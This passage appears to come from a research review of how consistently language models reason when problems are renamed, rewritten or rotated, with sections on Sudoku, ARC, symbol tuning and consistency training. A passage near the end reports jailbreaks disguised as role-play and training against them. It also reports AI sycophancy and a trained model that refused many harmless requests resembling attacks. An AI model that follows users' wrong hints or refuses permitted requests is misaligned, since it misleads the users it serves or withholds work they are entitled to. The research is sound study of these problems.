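Across the 18 models, renaming lowered scores by a median of about one point for descriptive names and about three points for each of the other kinds of name. Rewriting the problems lowered scores by a median of about 12 points. Hao and colleagues report 10.3 in their summary, but the median of their model-by-model results is higher. Misleading and garbled names lowered every model's score. If names had no effect, chance would have raised some scores, so the effect is probably real, though small.

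Some failures after renaming appear to come from abandoned attempts rather than faulty reasoning. When misleading names caused Claude Opus 4 to fail a problem it had solved before, its new answer was extremely short or less than a quarter as long as the old one in 63% of cases. A form of canonicalisation may help. On 100 problems with garbled names, o3 solved 48 with the usual instructions and 58 when told to change the names back into clear symbols, although this difference could be due to chance.

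The drop on rewritten problems is harder to interpret. A rewrite changes the answer, so it is not a label-preserving transformation, and it can make a problem harder. Hao and colleagues had another model, which was not shown any test results, compare the difficulty of each original and its rewrite. It rated 487 of the rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with about 10 for the whole set. The largest drop from renaming on the same problems was 2.0 points. Much of the apparent difference between renaming and rewriting may therefore come from difficulty.

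A rewritten problem can also leave out the part that a model solved. One 1938 problem let contestants choose between a question about determinants and one about quadratic polynomials. o3 solved the polynomial question but failed the rewrite, which contains only a longer question about determinants. This failure is weak evidence for Hao and colleagues' conclusion that models have trouble carrying a proof plan into a new setting, because o3 had not used the determinant plan on the original problem.

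### How a three-point drop becomes a 40% loss

PutnamGAP's most striking figures are its loss rates. If a model solves $s$ problems in both forms, and solves another $b$ in the original form only, its loss rate is

$$\frac{b}{b+s}.$$

The median loss rate was 40% for renaming and 70% for rewriting. These figures are much larger than the drops in accuracy because the loss rate is a share of the problems the model originally solved, not of all problems, and it excludes problems the model solved only after the change.

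Suppose a model solves 250 of 1,000 problems. After renaming, it fails 100 of those and solves 70 that it had failed before. Its loss rate, the share of originally solved problems that it fails after renaming, is 40%, but its score falls only from 25% to 22%. LLaDA-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose even though its loss rate was 28%.

Chance can also produce a high loss rate. Suppose the model always solves 100 of the 1,000 problems, solves another 300 half of the time, and never solves the rest. On average it gets 250 right, of which 150 come from the uncertain group. If we ask the same questions again in the same words, it will fail about half of those 150, which is a loss rate of 30% (75 of 250). It will also solve about 75 problems that it failed the first time, so its accuracy will stay about the same.

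Hao and colleagues asked each model each question only once, so they can't subtract this baseline. Another of their experiments suggests that the baseline matters. They gave four models a second attempt at renamed problems that the models had failed after solving the originals. With no help and no change in wording, the models solved between 23% and 27% of them, depending on the kind of renaming. For rewritten problems the figure was 16%. Many of the failures were therefore not permanent, but the recovery rate doesn't show how many were caused by the renaming. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time under any names would have the same recovery rate as one that always solves the original and solves the renamed version a quarter of the time. To distinguish these cases, one would have to repeat the originals as well.

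Chance can't explain the drop on rewritten problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 87 original problems and their rewrites three times each, and its accuracy was 20 to 26 points lower on the rewrites every time. Hao and colleagues did not repeat their test of the renamed versions in this way.

They also tested a stronger, newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. Some requests failed, leaving 76 to 87 usable pairs for each variant. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with garbled names and from 56.6% to 32.9% on rewritten problems. The other three kinds of renaming lowered accuracy by three to eight points, which could be chance. So newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to names, but the sample is small.

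### Earlier warnings

Concern about this kind of inconsistency grew in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from researchers at Apple. They turned grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) summarises the result as substantial variance between instances of the same task. New names preserve the answer, but new numbers usually change it and can make the arithmetic harder, so the benchmark tested more than invariance.

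In another 2024 project, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models did best on logic problems when the premises appeared in the order a proof would use them, and that other orders could lower accuracy by more than 30%. The models in both projects are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues' more recent tests of small models include problems with reordered premises. LLaDA-8B had an any-view correctness of 31.8% and an all-view correctness of 11.4% on these, but there were only 44 problems.

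### Why recent benchmarks disagree

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguises problems from AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, writing the text back and forth across a grid, or alternating the words of two different problems. Every change is reversible, and the prompt explains how to undo it. The best models were largely resilient to these changes, notably GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. The five models with downloadable weights did much worse, with accuracy falling by up to 54% on average and by up to 100% on some transformations.

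These transformations preserve the answer, but they add work because the model has to recover the problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens before finishing. A refusal also does not show whether the model could have solved the problem. The models that passed therefore passed a hard test, but the failures do not show that milder changes, such as renaming a variable, would also make models fail.

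Other researchers emphasise the models' fragility. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs GSM8K problems with versions that have the same meaning, then examines the models' internal activations to find where failures arise. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses satisfiability problems in which each clause has two parts joined by "or". It varies the problems' structure, makes changes that preserve meaning, such as reordering the clauses, and checks whether the truth values a model proposes satisfy the formula. It reports weaknesses that do not show up in overall accuracy.

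These findings can be compatible with stable average accuracy, but high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. If a model scores 98% both before and after a change, the change broke at most 2% of the problems, because the model failed only 2% afterwards, and the model solved at least 96% of the problems in both versions. At 50%, there is no such guarantee, since the model could have solved one half of the problems before the change and the other half afterwards. High average scores on easy tests are therefore good evidence of consistency, but moderate scores on hard tests are not.

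The way researchers select results can also make models look fragile. In one example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about explaining such failures, expert edits that didn't change the answer lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a problem from 70% to 20%. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes how the competition labels problems that a model always solves in their original form. The competition tests seven kinds of change and calls the model's success "spurious" if the largest drop in accuracy is at least 25 percentage points.

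Taking the largest of several drops exaggerates the effect of chance. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem 90% of the time, and researchers run each version ten times. There is about a 40% chance that the model will answer correctly in seven or fewer of the ten runs on at least one of the seven changed versions. The problem would then count as spuriously solved, even though the changes had no effect. More attempts per version would make this error rarer.

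### Humanity's First Exam and models of late 2026

The most recent models still make a few mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

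The stricter score, which requires several correct answers, reflects random variation as well as sensitivity to the question. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 88.5% of the time, so most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8% could occur even if the variants made no difference. The variants also aren't strictly equivalent, because they can change the objects or layout as well as the wording. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether models reason consistently when someone renames a variable or reorders the premises.

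*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on longer agentic tasks, with and without mid-task disturbances. Models with the same score on undisturbed tasks could lose very different amounts when disturbed. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on one set of tasks but only average on another. The disturbances are not equivalent rewrites, so the losses do not measure invariance, but they suggest that a model's robustness on one kind of task poorly predicts its robustness on another.

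## Whether training on equivalent versions makes language models invariant

Training on transformed copies of problems can make a language model more consistent, but the improvement may not spread very far. Suppose a model trains on logic problems with renamed variables. It might then do better on any of the following:

- new problems with the same kinds of names
- new names that never occurred in training
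- new kinds of change, such as listing the premises in a different order
- ordinary language, such as a word problem in which Alice becomes Maria

Most experiments test only new problems. This is true of EvolProver, of the models fine-tuned on perturbed programming tasks, and largely of the small transformers trained on renamed formulas. Even transfer to new problems can fail. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a prover on transformed versions of 25 inequalities, and it barely improved on versions of 50 others.

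### Random orientations in Sudoku

A language model usually reads a Sudoku board as a line of 81 cells, row by row. In that line, a cell's right-hand neighbour comes one place after it, and the cell below comes nine places after it. Rotating the board a quarter turn clockwise moves the right-hand neighbour below the cell, so the distance between them in the line grows from one place to nine.

Hong and colleagues prove that this makes exact equivariance very restrictive for an attention head whose only positional information is distance along the line. The head would have to sort the 161 possible distances, from −80 to 80, into three classes consisting of zero, the other even numbers, and the odd numbers. It could not distinguish the next cell from one 79 places away. Standard position codes distinguish these distances, so they don't guarantee the symmetry, and a model has to learn it. In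 a small pilot, the researchers replaced distances along the line with distances in rows and columns, ignoring direction. Rotations and reflections preserve these distances. The success rate of a model with 5 million parameters rose from 8.7% to 25.6%.

Their main experiments change the training data and keep the network the same. In presentation randomisation, each training board appears in one of its eight orientations, chosen at random, and the solution is transformed to match. Because the networks are diffusion models, the researchers also had to choose which cells to hide during training, and they compared two kinds of partial board. Random states hide a random selection of the cells that were blank in the puzzle. Reasoning states show the board at successive stages of a solver's work, hiding only the cells the solver has not yet filled in. Both kinds used the same puzzles and hid the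 same numbers of cells.

| Partial boards in training | Orientation | Average success | Success in the worst orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | Fixed | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Random states | Randomised | 39.2% | 23.6% |
| Reasoning states | Fixed | 38.1% | 19.5% |
| Reasoning states | Randomised | 39.5% | 23.8% |

*Models with 100 million parameters, tested on 500 new puzzles. The last column comes from 16 attempts per orientation, so chance makes it somewhat too low.*

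Randomising the orientation improved the worst case with both kinds of board, but it raised average success only with reasoning states. When the researchers also matched how much weight training gave to each cell, randomisation lowered average success by 1.00 percentage points with random states and raised it by 1.44 points with reasoning states. The model trained on reasoning states in random orientations still finished 0.65 points below the one trained on random states in a fixed orientation. At this size, randomisation mostly offset the harm from training on reasoning states.

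Hong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reuse. Each puzzle supplies about seven reasoning states. If they all appear in the same orientation, the effects of that orientation on the network's parameters can add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose training draws $n$ partial boards in blocks, and keeps each puzzle in one random orientation throughout a block. If block $b$ contains $n_b$ draws, the covariance of the average gradient is

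$$\frac{\Sigma}{n}+\alpha C,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_b n_b(n_b-1)}{n^2}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single draw, and $C$ measures how strongly boards from the same puzzle push the parameters in a shared direction that depends on orientation. With eight draws, $\alpha$ is 7/8 if the orientations never change, 3/8 if they change once halfway through, and 0 if they change at every draw.

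In a model with 50 million parameters, the total size of $C$ in the last layers was about 11 times as large for reasoning states as for random states, so fresh orientations should help reasoning states more. To test this, the researchers varied only how often the orientation changed, and measured success in the worst orientation as a percentage of success in the best. When each puzzle kept one orientation, randomisation helped reasoning states only 0.06 points more than it helped random states. The difference was 2.44 and 3.13 points with two intermediate schedules, and 4.30 points with a fresh orientation every time. Some of this effect may have little to do with reasoning, because boards whose cells appeared one at a time in random order, with no solver involved, showed a smaller effect of the same kind.

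The largest gains came from fine-tuning LLaDA-8B, the diffusion language model whose answers depended so heavily on a board's orientation.

| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy | All-view correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sudoku training | 88.2% | 47.7% |
| Random orientations | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| Reasoning states | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| Reasoning states in random orientations | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Matched random states | 86.8% | 47.0% |
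| Matched random states in random orientations | 88.5% | 52.6% |

*LLaDA-8B on 500 new puzzles, each in eight orientations. The last two rows match the reasoning states in their puzzles and numbers of hidden cells.*

The model that scored 47.7% had already been through ordinary Sudoku fine-tuning, so the rise to 86.1% does not include the gain from that training. Reasoning states alone account for 27.1 of the 38.4 points. Randomisation adds the other 11.3 but has no effect when added to ordinary training.

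Higher accuracy alone would also produce much of the rise. If a model's successes in the eight orientations were independent, raising its accuracy from 88.2% to 96.6% would raise the share of boards it gets right in all eight from 37% to 76%. The best model still failed about one board in seven in at least one orientation. Repeated attempts at the same orientation almost always agreed, so these failures come from the orientation rather than from chance.

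For puzzles like Sudoku, checking answers can improve results more than this kind of training. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 50-million-parameter model had a success rate of 42.9%, and randomised reasoning states raised it to 46.8%. Giving the ordinarily fine-tuned model eight attempts and selecting an answer with a Sudoku checker raised its rate from 42.9% to 91.6%.

All these experiments test new puzzles under the same symmetries as in training. The researchers also relabelled the digits, the Sudoku equivalent of renaming variables, and randomisation again helped reasoning states more than it helped ordinary training. They trained only on grids, so they did not measure whether the gains carry over to mathematics or code.

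### Rotated and recoloured ARC puzzles

Augmentation has been especially popular for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Rotating every grid in the puzzle or swapping two colours throughout gives another puzzle whose answer is changed in the same way.

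The colours work like variable names. If the rule is to fill every closed shape with blue, swapping blue and red changes the rule to filling them with red. The swap must be applied to the examples, the new grid and the answer. Some of the new puzzles are less natural than the originals, since a quarter turn makes falling blocks move sideways, but their answers are still correct.

In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used these transformations for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the puzzle it is about to solve. They hold back one of the example pairs as a practice question, make transformed copies of that practice puzzle, and fine-tune a small set of extra weights on them. The model then answers several versions of the real puzzle, and they choose among the answers by vote. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way. Combining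 test-time training with a method that writes programs raised the score to 61.9%, about the average human score.

This method does not have to make the model invariant, because it trains separate weights for each puzzle and still relies on a vote among versions.

Two much smaller networks from 2025 also depended on augmentation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored about 45% on the original ARC puzzles, has 7 million. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model by changing one part of the method at a time. Training on transformed puzzles was critical, but about 300 versions of each puzzle worked almost as well as the 1,000 the model's developers used. Voting over the answers to different versions afterwards made much less difference.

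The same analysis found little transfer between puzzles. The network scored about 41% with its full training data and about 31% when it trained only on the example pairs of the test puzzles. Most of its success therefore came from practising variants of those puzzles. It also received a separate identifier for each version of a puzzle, so it could learn the versions as separate tasks.

General-purpose models have since overtaken these specialised systems. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on that set, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model therefore no longer has to be built and trained for ARC puzzles to solve them, although it is unclear from the score whether OpenAI trained on transformed grids.

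### Easier and harder versions of word problems

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) finds that some versions of a problem are much more useful for training than others, a difference that random transformations don't take into account. The paper uses the templates of GSM-Symbolic, including one about how long it will take someone to peel and sauté a certain amount of food. A program can change the name, the food and the numbers without changing the steps of the solution.

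To estimate how difficult a version is for a model, the researchers average the model's internal activations over its response to get a vector $H$. They compare this with the vectors for 200 correct responses to other versions of the same template, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$(H-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(H-\mu).$$

A high value means the response is unlike the model's successful ones. A search then changes the template's details, usually one at a time, and keeps the versions with the highest values. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the versions the search explored than on the original problems, and 2.2% lower on randomly chosen versions. Because the search is designed to find failures, the 9.0% figure does not estimate how much ordinary rewording lowers accuracy.

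For the training experiment, the researchers collected versions that Llama-3.1-8B had failed and divided them into three equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on worked solutions to each group, then tested all the copies on templates not in the training data.

| Training versions | All test versions | Easiest former failures | Middle former failures | Hardest former failures |
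|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easiest third | 72.9% | 78.2% | 60.2% | 36.8% |
| Middle third | 81.1% | 75.9% | 85.7% | 53.4% |
| Hardest third | 83.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

*Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns contain only test versions that the original model failed, which is why the first row has zeros.*

Training on the hardest versions gave the best overall result, though it did a few points worse on the easiest problems that the original model had failed. The three training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences in their results. No copy of the model was trained on worked solutions to untransformed problems, so some of the gain over the original model may come from the solutions rather than the variation.

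This is transfer to new problems under a kind of change seen in training. The scores are also averages over versions, so they don't show whether the model became more likely to answer every version of a problem correctly.

### Labels with no meaning

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". But words like these reveal the task, so a model may rely on them and ignore the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced such labels with arbitrary ones like "foo" and "bar" and fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on the result. They trained the models on 22 datasets with about 30,000 labels, then tested them on 11 other datasets with labels from a separate set of about 270,000.

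| Model size | Natural labels: before | Natural labels: after | Arbitrary labels: before | Arbitrary labels: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

*Average accuracy when the prompt also contains instructions. Guessing would score 42.4%.*

Replacing natural labels with arbitrary ones lowered the largest model's accuracy by 11.5 points before symbol tuning and by 4.4 points afterwards. After tuning, the choice of labels made almost no difference to the smallest model's accuracy, but this was partly because its accuracy with natural labels had fallen.

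The researchers also tried swapping the natural labels, marking every positive review "negative" and vice versa. Training had included no such swaps, and they are harder to handle because the labels' familiar meanings now give the wrong answer. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by between 26.5 and 34.0 points, depending on the model, but the average was still not significantly better than guessing.

The models also improved on some formal tasks, although their additional training used only ordinary language. On puzzles such as finding the rule that removes the last item of a list, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. These gains don't show that practice with renamed formulas would make a model more consistent on word problems, because they measure accuracy rather than invariance and the transfer was from language to formal tasks.

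### Training a model to ignore hints

Consistency training gives more direct evidence about new kinds of change. It aims to stop a model from changing its answer because of something irrelevant in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions without hints, then fine-tuned it to give the same reasoning and answers when hints were added. Like Abu-Mostafa's virtual examples, this requires no correct labels.

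The researchers trained a model on one kind of hint, a suggested answer, and tested it on that hint and eight other influences. For comparison, they trained a control model on its own answers to questions without hints.

| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer, as in training | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
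| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Swapping the order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

*Effect of each influence on GPT-3.5, in percentage points. For swapped answers, the figure is how often the model changed its choice.*

All the test questions came from datasets outside the training set, so the first row shows transfer to new problems. The average for the eight untrained influences fell by 37%, compared with 12% for the control, so there was also some transfer to new kinds of change. Varied training helped, as the average fell by only 20% when the researchers used a single wording of the suggested answer instead of many.

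The method did not help with swapped answers, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because a swap adds no text for the model to ignore. Learning to disregard added remarks also did not make the model answer paraphrased questions more consistently. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions and checked by hand that the correct answers stayed the same. They then measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1 bit if they divide evenly between two answers. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

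Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and compared it with a variant that works on a model's internal activations. The variant penalises the squared difference

$$\|h_\theta(\text{question with hint})-h_{\text{original}}(\text{question})\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation at a given layer and position, averaged over all layers and the positions that the two prompts share after the hint. They again trained on a user's suggested answer and tested the models on a separate set of questions.

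| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

*How often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.*

Accuracy on questions without hints changed by less than three points in each case. The researchers also trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the prompt disguises them, for example as role-play. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching outputs lowered the success rate of such attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became less sensitive to the difference between attacks and harmless requests that resembled them, and on one test it answered 73.1% of these harmless requests instead of 98.1%.

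A suggested answer can be useful evidence too, because users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Training a model to ignore the names in a program has the same problem, because those names are often good evidence of what the author intended.

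Gupta and colleagues also tested new members of the trained family by moving the suggestion, which always came before the question in training, to a different place in the prompt. When it came at the very end, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its influence on wrong answers. The stronger initial influence of some positions does not explain this failure. Among suggestions that the original Llama-3.1-8B followed about equally often, matching activations removed 82% of the influence when the suggestion came before the answer options and only 17% when it came after them. Chua and colleagues had varied the position in training, which may be one reason they saw broader transfer.

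Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answer it gives without the hint, even if that answer is wrong or harmful. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on disguised requests that the model had refused in their plain form. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Facts stated in only one direction

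The training data in these experiments contain examples of the symmetry. A harder test is whether a model applies a symmetry to a fact it has seen in only one form. For example, if Ada Smith is the composer of a certain symphony, then the composer of that symphony is Ada Smith. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of this kind, giving each in only one order. When GPT-3 had learned facts with the description first, it could produce the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but it almost never produced the description from the name.

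The training data also contained other facts in both orders, so the model could have learned from them that the order doesn't matter. It did not transfer this symmetry to the remaining facts, which were of the same kind, even though the training data included many paraphrases of each.

The failure occurs with facts that a model has to recall from training. If the prompt contains the fact, models can usually reverse it, so they do not lack the concept of identity. The likely cause is that learning to predict the next word in "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not directly make A more probable after B.

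Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because ordinary text mentions celebrities far more often than their parents, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Later work mostly overcomes the problem with augmentation that supplies the missing direction. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on ordinary text and reversed copies of it, in some cases keeping names intact, which greatly reduced the difference between the two directions. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write out reversals and other consequences of its training documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data, which also helped.

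Diffusion models instead learn to fill in hidden words from the text on either side. The developers of LLaDA-8B reported that, given a line of a poem, it was better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before but worse at supplying the line after. This training did not teach the model the symmetries of a Sudoku board, however.
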